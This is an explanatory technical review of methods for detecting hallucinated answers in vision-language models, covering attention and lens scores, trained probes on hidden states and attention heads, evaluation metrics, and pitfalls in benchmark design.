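# Detecting hallucinated answers in vision-language models: trained probes, meaning-preserving perturbations and their costs

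## What counts as a hallucination when a whole answer is judged?

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. When it is asked about a photograph, its text answer sometimes includes claims that the photograph does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Hallucination detection is the attempt to find these errors automatically, usually without a person looking at the picture or a known correct answer to compare against.

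Object-level detection scores each object word in an answer for whether that object is in the image, while response-level detection gives the whole answer one hallucination score, whatever kind of error it contains. Much of the early research dealt with object words, whose correct labels are easiest to establish, but someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs all of it assessed.

### From image patches to an answer

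Most vision-language models have a vision encoder, a connector and a language model, the three parts that Park and Li (2025) describe in *GLSIM*. The encoder divides the image into small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The connector converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. LLaVA-1.5, an open model from 2023 that appears in much of this research, turns each image into 576 vectors. The system also splits the question into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The language model then receives the image and question vectors as a single sequence.

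This sequence passes through a stack of layers (32 in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5). Each layer computes a new vector for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. By the middle layers, the hidden state of the word "dog" reflects the surrounding text and the image as well as the word itself.

Information passes between tokens only through attention, as *PAS* (Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues, 2025) points out. At each layer, the model computes a set of weights for every token over the tokens before it. The weights sum to 1 and determine how much each earlier token contributes to the new hidden state. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Because the image can affect a word in the answer only through attention, researchers often use attention weights as a rough measure of how much that word depended on the image.

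After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It selects a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats until the answer is complete. No step checks the finished answer against the image. When a user asks what colour a banana is, the text alone makes "yellow" likely. This expectation, called the language prior, can lead the model to answer "yellow" even when the photograph shows a green banana.

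### Objects and whole answers

Suppose a photograph shows two dogs asleep under a table, and a model answers, "Three dogs are sleeping on a table." An object-level detector scores only the words "dogs" and "table". Both objects are in the picture, so even a perfect object-level detector finds no hallucination, although the answer is wrong about how many dogs there are and where they are.

Park and Li define an object-level detector as a score that estimates, for a given object and input, how likely the object is to be present. For whole answers, *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) defines a score s(image, question, answer) between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the answer is to be hallucinated. The detector flags the answer when s reaches a threshold τ. Detection research is mostly about how to compute s. The choice of τ depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a false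 alarm.

In *Beyond Logit Lens*, Phukan, Divyansh and colleagues (2024) tested how well a check for presence detects other kinds of error. They used the logit lens, which converts the hidden state of an image patch into word probabilities, to see whether any patch matched the words of an answer. The check performed close to chance on questions about attributes, comparisons and spatial relations. If a model says that a ball is blue, the logit lens can confirm that something in the picture is blue, but it may be the sky rather than the ball.

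Their alternative, which later papers call Contextual Lens, averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at a middle layer. It then measures the similarity between this average and the hidden state of each image patch, and keeps the highest value. A low maximum suggests that no part of the image supports the answer. On comparison questions with the model Qwen2-VL-7B, Contextual Lens reached a mean average precision (a measure related to AUC-PR, defined below) of 0.685, compared with 0.558 for the logit lens and 0.548 for guessing. On counting questions, the model's own token probabilities did better, scoring 0.956 compared with 0.889 for Contextual Lens. Phukan and colleagues suggest that this is because a patch showing a car has little in common with the word "two".

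*Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a second well-known score, the summed visual attention ratio (SVAR). For one object word, SVAR adds up the attention weights on all image tokens, averages the total over heads and sums it over layers 5 to 18. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions for 2,000 photographs, real objects tended to have higher SVAR values than hallucinated ones.

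Park and colleagues applied both scores to whole answers. They averaged SVAR over every token in the answer and reversed the sign of both scores, so that low attention or low similarity counted as a sign of hallucination. The table compares their results with those that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) obtained on object words with the same model in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. The figures are AUROC in percent, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 50.

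| What LLaVA-1.5-7B produced | Tested by | SVAR | Contextual Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object words in captions | Chen and colleagues | 81.1 | 79.3 |
| Answers on MMVet (open questions mixing several skills) | Park and colleagues | 29.3 | 70.8 |
| Answers on VisualCoT (questions about a marked region) | Park and colleagues | 44.5 | 58.3 |
| Answers on ViLP (pictures that fit or defy expectation) | Park and colleagues | 50.6 | 56.7 |
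| Answers on CVBench (counting, position, depth) | Park and colleagues | 48.7 | 51.1 |

SVAR's 29.3 on MMVet is well below guessing, so wrong answers tended to have more attention on the image than right ones. Reversing the sign again would raise the score to 70.7 on that benchmark but would not make the method reliable. SVAR stays near 50 on the other three benchmarks with either sign, and it scores 54.6 on MMVet with the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

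Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest why SVAR transfers so badly. Hallucinated objects tend to come late in a long caption, and a word's position alone, with no information about the image, detected them with an AUROC of 83.4 on LLaVA-1.5-7B, better than SVAR. On the 13-billion-parameter version, they compared the effects of deleting the sentences before an object word and replacing them with uninformative text. They attributed about 93% of the resulting change in SVAR to position. Word position gives no such help in a short answer to a question, and an average over all the answer's tokens may partly reflect its length. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) also casts doubt on SVAR's premise, reporting that real and hallucinated objects receive equally strong visual attention in the middle-to-late layers, though these only partly overlap with the layers SVAR uses.

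Contextual Lens performs somewhat better. Park and colleagues class it as an object-level method, but that label is only loosely accurate, since Phukan and colleagues designed it to average over a whole answer and tested it on short factual answers. Its near-chance result on CVBench is consistent with the weakness on counting that Phukan and colleagues had already found.

### Correctness and grounding

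To test a response-level detector, researchers need to know which answers are hallucinated. Most use the simpler test of whether an answer matches a reference. For each open question, Park and colleagues gave GPT-5 the reference and the model's answer and asked whether the answer was correct. They took the majority of three verdicts and counted every answer judged wrong as a hallucination. GPT-5 did not have to judge whether the image supported the answer.

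Counting every answer that fails to match the reference as a hallucination includes more than invented content. If someone asks how many dogs are under the table and the reference answer is "two", both "I cannot tell" and "some dogs" count as hallucinations, though neither states anything false. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) consider hallucination and error equivalent for multiple-choice and short answers. They prefer the term "error detection" because wrong longer answers include omissions and over-cautious non-answers as well as fabrications.

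An answer can also match the reference label without being grounded, meaning that it doesn't depend on what the image shows. For example, a model that says a yellow banana is "yellow" may be relying on the language prior alone. Checking for grounding therefore needs a different test. Chen and colleagues tested object words by replacing the photograph with a blank grey image. When the model still predicted the hallucinated word, they classed the error as language-based.

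Some studies label unsupported content directly. In *Reference-free Hallucination Detection for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2024) annotated model-written descriptions of 500 photographs by hand, sentence by sentence. This is slower and less common than judging whether a whole answer is correct. Correctness is a reasonable target for a user who only wants to know whether to rely on an answer. However, a detector's success at predicting correctness is weaker evidence that it has picked up a failure to use the image, particularly when answers are long.

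### Measuring a detector

For example, a detector might score eight answers, giving the four wrong ones 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the four right ones 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1.

AUROC compares every wrong answer with every right one, without using a threshold. The wrong answer has the higher score in 13 of the 16 pairs, so AUROC is 0.81.

AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the detector flags. If we go down the list from the highest score, the precision at each wrong answer is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6. The average of these values, a standard estimate of the area, is 0.85. Random guessing would score about 0.5 because half the answers are wrong.

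*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) uses detection accuracy, the share of answers that a fixed threshold sorts correctly. With a threshold of 0.75, the detector flags two of the four wrong answers and passes all four right ones, so its accuracy is 75%.

Coverage at risk is the largest share of questions that a system can answer while keeping its error rate under a set limit. Suppose the limit is 20% and the system withholds its highest-scoring answers. It can release the two with the lowest scores, which are both right. The third is wrong, so releasing it would raise the error rate to 33%, and releasing more answers after that never brings the rate back down to 20%. Coverage is therefore two of the eight answers, or 25%.

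Now suppose the same detector runs on a stronger model. There are still four wrong answers with the same scores, but each earlier right answer is replaced by four right answers with that same score.

| Measure | 4 wrong, 4 right | 4 wrong, 16 right |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| AUC-PR | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| AUC-PR from guessing | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Detection accuracy, threshold 0.75 | 75% | 90% |
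| Detection accuracy if nothing is flagged | 50% | 80% |
| Coverage at 20% risk | 25% | 100% |

The detector separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as before, so AUROC doesn't change. AUC-PR falls because the detector now wrongly flags more right answers. Accuracy rises to 90%, although the detector still misses half the errors. Coverage at 20% risk reaches 100% because the model's error rate is exactly 20% without any filtering. Even a perfect ranking cannot exceed a coverage of a/(1 − r), where a is the model's accuracy and r the permitted risk. For the twelve models in Seifi and colleagues' tests, which got 55.6% of long-form questions right on average, the maximum coverage at 20% risk is about 70%.

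The same effect is large in published results. On M-HalDetect, a set of image descriptions, Li and colleagues give a guessing level for AUC-PR of 29.29 for single sentences and 64.05 for whole passages. On their own hand-labelled descriptions, the levels are 35.71 and 83.00. With the model MiniGPT-4v, a score based on average token probability reached 84.29 on those hand-labelled passages, only 1.29 points above guessing. A consistency check with the same model scored 42.14 on M-HalDetect sentences, nearly 13 points above guessing. The choice of positive class also matters. Jiang and colleagues reported an average precision of up to 88% for SVAR, but they counted real objects as the positives, and about 70% of their object words were real. AUC-PR is therefore hard to interpret without its guessing level, as is accuracy without the score for flagging nothing.

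### What detection costs

Response-level methods tend to need at least one of three things: labelled answers, repeated sampling or an entailment model. A probe, a small classifier trained on a frozen model's internal signals, needs answers that someone has marked as right or wrong. Methods that look for inconsistency need repeated sampling, and ten extra answers to a question take roughly ten times the original computation. To decide which answers agree, many of these methods use an entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, because answers such as "two dogs" and "a pair of dogs" share a meaning but few words. Zhang and colleagues put two answers in the same group only if each entails the other. "Two dogs are asleep" entails "some dogs are asleep", but the reverse does not hold, so these stay apart. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the sampled answers after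 such grouping, so it needs both repeated sampling and an entailment model. With ten samples, Seifi and colleagues count up to 90 calls to the entailment model for a single question. Park and colleagues designed VAUQ to avoid all three requirements.

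## How does a trained probe find hallucinated answers in hidden states?

A probe learns from labelled examples to predict whether an answer is wrong, using the hidden states that the vision-language model computes as it processes the answer. The model's weights stay fixed while the probe is trained.

### The linear probe

The simplest probe takes one hidden state and computes a weighted sum. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, use this form as a baseline for judging whole answers from text models. With a constant term included, it is

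p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a single number, the bias. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results to get w · h, then adds b. The sigmoid function σ converts this total into a value between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the answer is hallucinated.

Training looks for the values of w and b that minimise the cross-entropy loss. For an answer with label y (1 if hallucinated, 0 if not), the loss is

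L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

If the probe outputs 0.9 for a hallucinated answer, the loss is 0.11. If it outputs 0.9 for a correct answer, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes result in a large loss.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and the training set held one wrong answer with state (2, 1) and one right answer with state (−2, 1). With w and b at zero, the probe outputs 0.5 for both, and the average loss is 0.69. The loss for each answer falls fastest when the weights move in the direction (y − p)h, which is (1, 0.5) for the wrong answer and (1, −0.5) for the right one. The average of the two is (1, 0). Adding half of this average to the weights gives w = (0.5, 0), and b stays at zero. The probe now outputs σ(1) = 0.73 for the wrong answer and σ(−1) = 0.27 for the right one, and the average loss drops to 0.31. The second number gets no weight because it was the same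 for both answers.

If a new answer has the hidden state (1, 3), the probe computes σ(0.5 × 1 + 0 × 3) = 0.62 and, with a threshold of 0.5, flags the answer. The model already computed the hidden state while generating the answer, so the probe adds almost no running time.

Real hidden states are much longer, with about 4,000 numbers in a 7-billion-parameter model. A probe with that many weights can fit accidents of its training set. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, measured this overfitting on text answers based on supplied documents. Without a limit on the probe's capacity, AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training answers than on the test answers. Compressing each state to 512 numbers before fitting the weights cut the gap to about 0.01. Another common remedy is a loss term that penalizes large weights.

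Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, offer an explanation for why a weighted sum can work. For three text models and three datasets, they subtracted the average hidden state of factual answers from that of hallucinated ones. The difference, which is (4, 0) in the toy example, gives a direction in the hidden states. An answer's position along this direction detected hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.834, while a full linear probe with a penalty on large weights reached 0.952. When they removed the direction from the hidden states, detection fell to 0.499, which is chance. They limit these conclusions to the setting they tested, in which the datasets supplied paired factual and hallucinated answers.

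### Which layer and which token

Whoever builds a probe has to choose a layer and a token to read, or combine several.

A probe usually works well on a layer in the middle of the network or somewhat later. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the best layers were 14 for Llama-3.1-8B, 16 for Mistral-7B and 18 for Qwen2.5-7B, and always using the middle layer reduced average AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.941. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, Mrykhin and Malykh found that the median best layer across three datasets was the 25th. The safest way to choose a layer is to compare several on labelled answers that are not used in the final test.

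Many probes use the hidden state of the answer's last token. Attention only reaches backwards, so this is the only token whose state can draw on the whole answer. Rathmayr and colleagues instead average the states of all the answer's tokens. They leave out the tokens of the question and source documents, which are the same whether or not the answer is faithful. The attention-pooling probe in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) learns an extra vector that gives each token a weight, then applies the usual formula to the weighted average of the tokens' states.

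### The 2024 study of vision-language models

Li and colleagues extended this approach to whole answers from vision-language models in 2024. They studied MiniGPT-4v, LLaVA-1.5-7B and three versions of LLaVA-1.6, all since superseded. For each model, they trained a classifier on about two-thirds of a dataset and tested it on the rest. The classifier's input was the last layer's hidden state, taken at the last token when classifying a whole passage.

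They chose the last layer after plotting hidden states from LLaVA-1.6-7B on one dataset. Right and wrong answers formed separate clusters at the last layer and overlapped at the fifth. They report no comparison with the middle layers, where probes have since done well in text models, so their results may understate what a probe could achieve.

Li and colleagues' classifier is a neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, so Park and colleagues are wrong to describe the method as "linear probing". Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, and a sigmoid produces the final score. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the network has about 1.1 million adjustable values, compared with 4,097 for a linear probe. It can also respond to combinations of features that no single weighted sum can represent, which affects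 how to interpret some of the results below.

The study used four sources of answers:

- POPE asks whether a named object is in a photograph. The absent objects are chosen at random, from common objects ("popular"), or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture ("adversarial").
- GQA supplied yes-or-no questions that also cover attributes and relations.
- M-HalDetect consists of detailed image descriptions with human annotations.
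- IHAD is Li and colleagues' own hand-labelled set of descriptions, which they generated with LLaVA-1.5-7B.

They compared the probe with two families of unsupervised scores. Average token probability is the mean negative log probability of the answer's tokens, so improbable text scores high. The consistency methods compare a sentence with ten descriptions sampled from the model. In the most successful version, an entailment model estimates how likely each sample is to contradict the sentence, and the score is the average of these estimates.

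The table gives AUC-PR for single sentences from M-HalDetect, where guessing scores 29.29.

| Model | Probe | Entailment-based consistency | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4v | 62.53 | 42.14 | 30.52 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.23 | 44.09 | 37.22 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 65.26 | 52.39 | 38.61 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 64.78 | 51.91 | 37.54 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 70.12 | 57.36 | 43.30 |

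The probe leads by at least 12 points for every model. But it was the only method trained on labelled sentences from the same dataset, so its lead reflects the benefit of those labels as well as the value of hidden states.

Scores are higher for whole passages, but so is the score from random guessing, because a passage counts as hallucinated if any part of it is. Li and colleagues left consistency methods out of this test because of the computation they require.

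| Model | M-HalDetect: probe | M-HalDetect: token probability | IHAD: probe | IHAD: token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 64.05 | 64.05 | 83.00 | 83.00 |
| MiniGPT-4v | 84.92 | 70.28 | 85.34 | 84.29 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89.41 | 72.78 | 94.08 | 87.50 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 85.91 | 72.89 | 93.09 | 87.38 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 86.54 | 73.32 | 94.07 | 87.63 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-13B | 91.22 | 81.23 | 96.03 | 90.23 |

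For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probe achieved 71% of the possible improvement over guessing on M-HalDetect and 65% on IHAD, even though its score was higher on IHAD (94.08, compared with 89.41 on M-HalDetect). For MiniGPT-4v, its IHAD score was only 2.34 points above guessing.

The highest scores came from the yes-or-no questions. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, the probe scored 97.86 on the random version of POPE, 97.85 on the popular version, 92.35 on the adversarial version and 82.84 on GQA. Average token probability scored slightly lower, at 95.89, 92.73, 86.82 and 78.45 respectively. Guessing would score between 48 and 49 on all four.

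### What the yes-or-no results measure

Li and colleagues supplied the answers themselves, entering every question once followed by "Yes" and once by "No" so that half of the entries would be wrong. This balances the labels, but it makes the task different from finding a model's own mistakes.

A model might answer 85 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Including both answers to each question in the test gives 200 entries, of which 100 are wrong. A detector that flags whichever answer the model considers less likely would catch 85 of the wrong entries and raise 15 false alarms, for an accuracy of 85%. In normal use, though, the model gives only the answer it considers more likely, so the same detector would flag nothing and miss all 15 errors. Good results on POPE can therefore come largely from the model's ability to answer the questions.

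The design is also why average token entropy scored close to guessing throughout. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are before it selects a word, so it is the same whether the next word entered is "Yes" or "No". Exactly one of those answers is wrong, and entropy could not have separated them. This result is therefore little evidence of whether entropy is useful for answers that a model has chosen itself.

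The classifier's hidden layers can also help it detect wrong answers. Suppose the hidden state separately encodes whether the entered answer is "Yes" and whether the object is present. The answer is wrong when exactly one of these is true. No weighted sum of the two facts can separate the two wrong combinations from the two right ones, because the totals for each pair add up to the same number. A network with hidden layers can separate them by combining the facts nonlinearly. Rathmayr and colleagues chose a linear probe because a multilayer probe can compute the label itself, which makes it harder to tell what the hidden states already contain.

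Each POPE image appears in several questions, and Li and colleagues do not report keeping all the questions about an image in the same part of the training/test split. Their guessing level of 48.73% suggests that they did not. If the "Yes" and "No" entries for every question had stayed together, exactly 50% of the test entries would be wrong, so some questions probably had their two entries in different parts of the split.

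Any overlap in images between the training and test sets probably made little difference on POPE. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same "Yes" and "No" design but kept each image in only one of the two sets. Its version of a last-layer probe scored 94.50 with LLaVA-1.5-7B, compared with an average of 96.02 over Li and colleagues' three POPE sets. The two classifiers may not be identical, but the high scores do not depend on shared images. Neither study describes a similar precaution for M-HalDetect, where the risk is arguably greater because sentences from one description share their preceding text as well as their image.

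### Answers the model did not write

Li and colleagues call an answer "self-generated" if the model under test wrote it and "hand-crafted" if it came from a person or another model. Only the IHAD descriptions are self-generated, and only when LLaVA-1.5-7B is the model under test. To get hidden states for hand-crafted answers, the researchers feed the finished text into the model, which processes it as though it had produced those words itself.

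This also changes what the consistency test measures. The labels in M-HalDetect apply to descriptions already in the dataset, so the test presumably compared another model's sentence with ten descriptions from the model under test. That is closer to measuring agreement between two models than the consistency of one model's answers.

Li and colleagues compared how much each method improved over guessing on M-HalDetect and IHAD with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Some methods improved more on M-HalDetect and others on IHAD, so they concluded that the source of an answer does not matter. This is weak evidence because the two datasets have different images and annotations, and guessing scores differ between them, which leaves different amounts of room for improvement.

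Research on text models gives better support for part of the claim. CH-Wang and colleagues ran answers written by Llama-2-13B through the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of the model, and found no significant difference in how well probes detected hallucinations. Rathmayr and colleagues always use a separate "observer" model, which only reads the answer. Their linear probes achieved AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894 on answers from six text models. Asking the same observers directly whether an answer was unsupported gave AUROCs of 0.418 to 0.728. In Mrykhin and Malykh's tests, probes generally worked best on answers from the model they had been trained with, but the largest model was usually best at detecting another model's errors.

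CH-Wang and colleagues trained some probes on hallucinations that Llama-2-13B had produced and others on artificial ones, made by editing either the answer or its source. They then tested both kinds of probe on the model's own hallucinations. The figures are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the last column shows the score of a random guesser tuned to do as well as possible.

| Task | Trained on model's own errors | Trained on artificial errors | Tuned guessing |
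|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Restaurant descriptions | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

On restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on artificial errors did no better than guessing. The comparison on news summaries is less even, because the artificial training set was also smaller.

Ready-made answers can contain shortcuts too. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, examined text benchmarks that supply both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a score based on word overlap between the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 without using a model's hidden states. On freely generated answers, probes trained on labels reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, but every method was near chance on RAGTruth. Rathmayr and colleagues, however, reported scores of almost 0.9 on RAGTruth. The difference may be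 because they trained on 15,090 answers, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained on about 400.

The M-HalDetect results are therefore more informative than those from POPE. *HalluWord* (2026) lists M-HalDetect among the datasets of real model responses, so the errors in that dataset came from a vision-language model. The results still don't show how well a probe would catch the tested model's own errors. *HalluWord* makes this easier to study by collecting answers from six vision-language models to the same questions about the same images, with hallucinated words labelled in each answer.

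### Small edits

Li and colleagues report that their probe failed to detect subtle errors that they inserted by hand. For example, if "There is a red apple and a cute kitten" correctly describes an image, changing "apple" to "orange" makes the sentence wrong but barely changes the hidden state at the final position, so the classifier receives nearly the same input for both versions.

One likely reason is that the probe reads the state at the end of the sentence, several words after the error, "orange". Attention could carry information about the mismatch forward, but that information would do little to help predict the next word, which is mainly what the model's last layers do. Much the same words could follow either sentence. The conflict with the image may be easier to detect at the word "orange".

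Averaging over all tokens would include the wrong word, but in a ten-token sentence it would contribute only a tenth of the result. Attention pooling could give it more weight. However, CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the useful signal could appear before the wrong word, as the model heads towards an error, or after it, once the model has processed the words it wrote.

Li and colleagues give no failure rate, and a model looking at an apple may rarely call it an orange. CH-Wang and colleagues' results suggest the problem can be serious, at least for text. Their probe for news summaries scored 0.75 on the model's own errors but only 0.17 on summaries that people had edited to introduce mistakes. On the other two tasks, where they altered the source material and left the answer unchanged, similar probes scored 0.90 and 0.94. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in annotation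 may account for part of the drop on summaries.

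## Which internal signals do newer probes read, and does a more complex probe help?

Li and colleagues' 2024 probe read a single hidden state from the last layer at the end of the answer. Probes from 2025 and 2026 instead read hidden states from before the answer begins, the outputs of attention heads, or the probabilities the model gives to words.

### Probing before the answer

Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026), in *HALP*, train probes to predict a hallucination before the model generates any token. The model processes the image and question once, and a probe reads one of three signals:

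- Visual features are the average of the vision encoder's output vectors, taken before the connector.
- The image-token state is the hidden state of the last image token, at one of five layers between the first and the last.
- The question-token state is the hidden state of the last question token, at the same five layers.

Only the third signal can depend on the question, because the image tokens come first in the sequence.

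Each signal and layer has its own probe, a neural network with hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. The data are 10,000 image-question pairs from six benchmarks, and two thirds of the questions are yes-or-no. Eight models answered the questions, and GPT-4 labeled each answer by comparing it with a reference. The labels therefore apply to the tested model's own answers, unlike those in the 2024 yes-or-no tests. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three annotators on 97% of a 200-answer sample. Training used 80% of the pairs, and the table shows AUROC on the rest for the best of the five layers.

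| Model | Visual features | Image-token state | Question-token state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B | 0.683 | 0.698 | 0.937 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.674 | 0.670 | 0.935 |
| Phi4-VL-5.6B | 0.617 | 0.786 | 0.931 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.724 | 0.689 | 0.927 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.770 | 0.759 | 0.926 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.787 | 0.668 | 0.922 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.611 | 0.627 | 0.905 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.683 | 0.709 | 0.672 |

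The best scores, about 0.93, came from question-token states. These states did worse than the other signals only on FastVLM-7B, where no probe worked well.

Kogilathota and colleagues present Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a model in which visual features are especially informative. The probe on those features reached 0.79, the best result in the visual-feature column, but the probe on the question-token state reached 0.92. The 0.79 is surprising because the visual probe had no access to the question. It gives every question about the same photograph the same score, so it must have learned which images tend to come with errors.

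Some images may be hard for the vision encoder. The probe may also detect which benchmark an image came from, since a diagram from a mathematics test looks different from a holiday photograph, and error rates differ between benchmarks. Repeated images could also help the probe if they appear in both the training and test sets, and Kogilathota and colleagues do not report keeping all the questions about an image in one set.

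### A hard question or a wrong answer?

A similar concern applies to the question-token results. Averaged over the eight models, error rates ranged from about 6% on the easiest topic to 47% on questions about video sequences. With HALP's mix of topics, a detector that used only each question's topic would have an AUROC of about 0.64, even though it could not tell right answers from wrong ones within any topic.

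The results by topic suggest that the probes benefit from this. Probes reading question-token states at the last layer had an average AUROC of 0.873 over all questions, but the highest for any single topic was 0.863, for questions about attributes such as colour and number. The AUROC was 0.694 for questions about people, landmarks and general knowledge, and 0.456 for video questions, although the whole dataset had only 170 of those.

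Even with more training, a pre-generation probe can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, because it reads the same hidden state each time. If a model samples ten answers to one question and three are wrong, the probe gives all ten the same score. At best, it can estimate that the question has a 30% error rate. On the 2024 yes-or-no tests, its AUROC would be exactly 0.5, for the same reason that token entropy failed there.

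The limit matters less when a model always selects its most likely token. The image and question then determine the answer, so the hidden state could in principle reveal a specific mistake. For a yes-or-no question, the model converts the state just before the answer into "Yes" or "No", so a probe on that state can effectively read the answer too. A long description leaves more room for errors that begin after the first word, and HALP's data contain few of those.

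Knowing that a question is hard is still useful because a system can then decline it or send it to a stronger model. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) built such a router for text models, using a probe on intermediate layers that adds less than 0.1% to the computation. HALP's probes take 10 to 15 milliseconds, less than 1% of the time needed to generate a full answer.

Refusing to answer when a probe predicts an error also withholds some correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong on about 6% of HALP's questions. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the last-layer question-token probe caught 57% of those errors, and 49% of the answers it flagged were wrong. For every 1,000 questions, refusing the flagged ones would stop about 34 of 60 wrong answers and withhold about 36 right ones. These figures are slightly optimistic because Kogilathota and colleagues chose the threshold on the test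 data.

### Attention-head outputs and the information bottleneck

VIB-Probe, from Zhang and colleagues, runs after the model has produced or processed the answer. It reads the output of every attention head at every layer. Unlike attention weights, a head's output also reflects what the earlier tokens contain.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 32 layers of 32 heads with 128 numbers each give 131,072 numbers for one token, compared with 4,096 in a hidden state. To limit overfitting, VIB-Probe compresses them to 256 numbers, using a training objective called the information bottleneck:

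minimise β · I(v; z) − I(z; y).

Here v is the set of head outputs, z is its compressed version, y is the label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises keeping details of v in z, the second rewards keeping information that predicts y, and the constant β sets the balance between them.

Mutual information is too hard to compute directly here, so the probe minimises an approximation. For each of the 256 numbers, a neural network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probe draws the number at random from that normal distribution. A weighted sum and a sigmoid then turn the 256 numbers into a hallucination probability. The loss is the usual cross-entropy plus

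β × the sum over all 256 numbers of ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

A number with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every answer is pure noise, so it carries no information and adds no penalty. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 is much more precise and adds a penalty of 3.8 before multiplying by β. If all 256 numbers were like that, the total penalty at VIB-Probe's highest β, 0.0003, would be 0.29. Keeping them would lower the total loss only if they reduced the cross-entropy by more than 0.29. During testing, the probe uses the means without adding noise.

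Zhang and colleagues tested four models: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the average AUROC. DHCP is an earlier probe trained on patterns of attention between text and image. AMBER contains yes-or-no questions about objects, attributes and relations.

| Data | Average token probability | Last-layer hidden state | DHCP | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
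| POPE | 0.643 | 0.939 | 0.951 | 0.959 |
| AMBER | 0.634 | 0.749 | 0.837 | 0.845 |
| M-HalDetect | 0.599 | 0.784 | 0.848 | 0.867 |
| COCO captions | 0.569 | 0.718 | 0.730 | 0.750 |

VIB-Probe has the best average on every dataset, but it leads DHCP by at most 0.02. The researchers supplied the "Yes" and "No" answers for POPE and AMBER, and LLaVA-1.5-7B generated the COCO captions used for all four models. As in the 2024 study, M-HalDetect is the most informative test.

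The improvement over the last-layer probe seems to require both a wide range of attention heads as input and a compression penalty that strictly limits what the probe keeps from them. When Zhang and colleagues removed only the penalty, AUC-PR on M-HalDetect fell from 82.35 to 71.91 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 80.79 to 67.34 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last-layer probe had scored 69.80 and 71.13, so without the penalty, reading every head was slightly better than reading one hidden state for the first model and worse for the second. With the penalty in place, restricting the probe to layers 9 to 24 of LLaVA-1.5-7B reduced the score to 69.18.

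The compressed probe, VIB-Probe, was also less sensitive to changes to the image. Zhang and colleagues rotated, blurred or changed the brightness of test images in ways that left the labels valid. On POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, VIB-Probe's AUROC fell from 0.965 to 0.888, while the last-layer probe's fell from 0.947 to 0.769.

### Many small detectors

*EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) also uses both hidden states and attention outputs, but trains a separate linear probe for each layer's hidden states and each attention head's output. Qwen2.5-VL-7B needs 784 probes for the attention heads and 28 for the layers. Each probe reads its signal averaged over all the answer's tokens. For hidden states, the method first applies principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the states vary most.

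Next, the method ranks the probes on held-out answers and shortlists the best 30 attention-head probes and the best 10 layer probes. It then selects up to ten of these, one at a time, each time adding the probe that most improves AUROC on a second held-out set. A final linear classifier combines the selected probes using learned weights.

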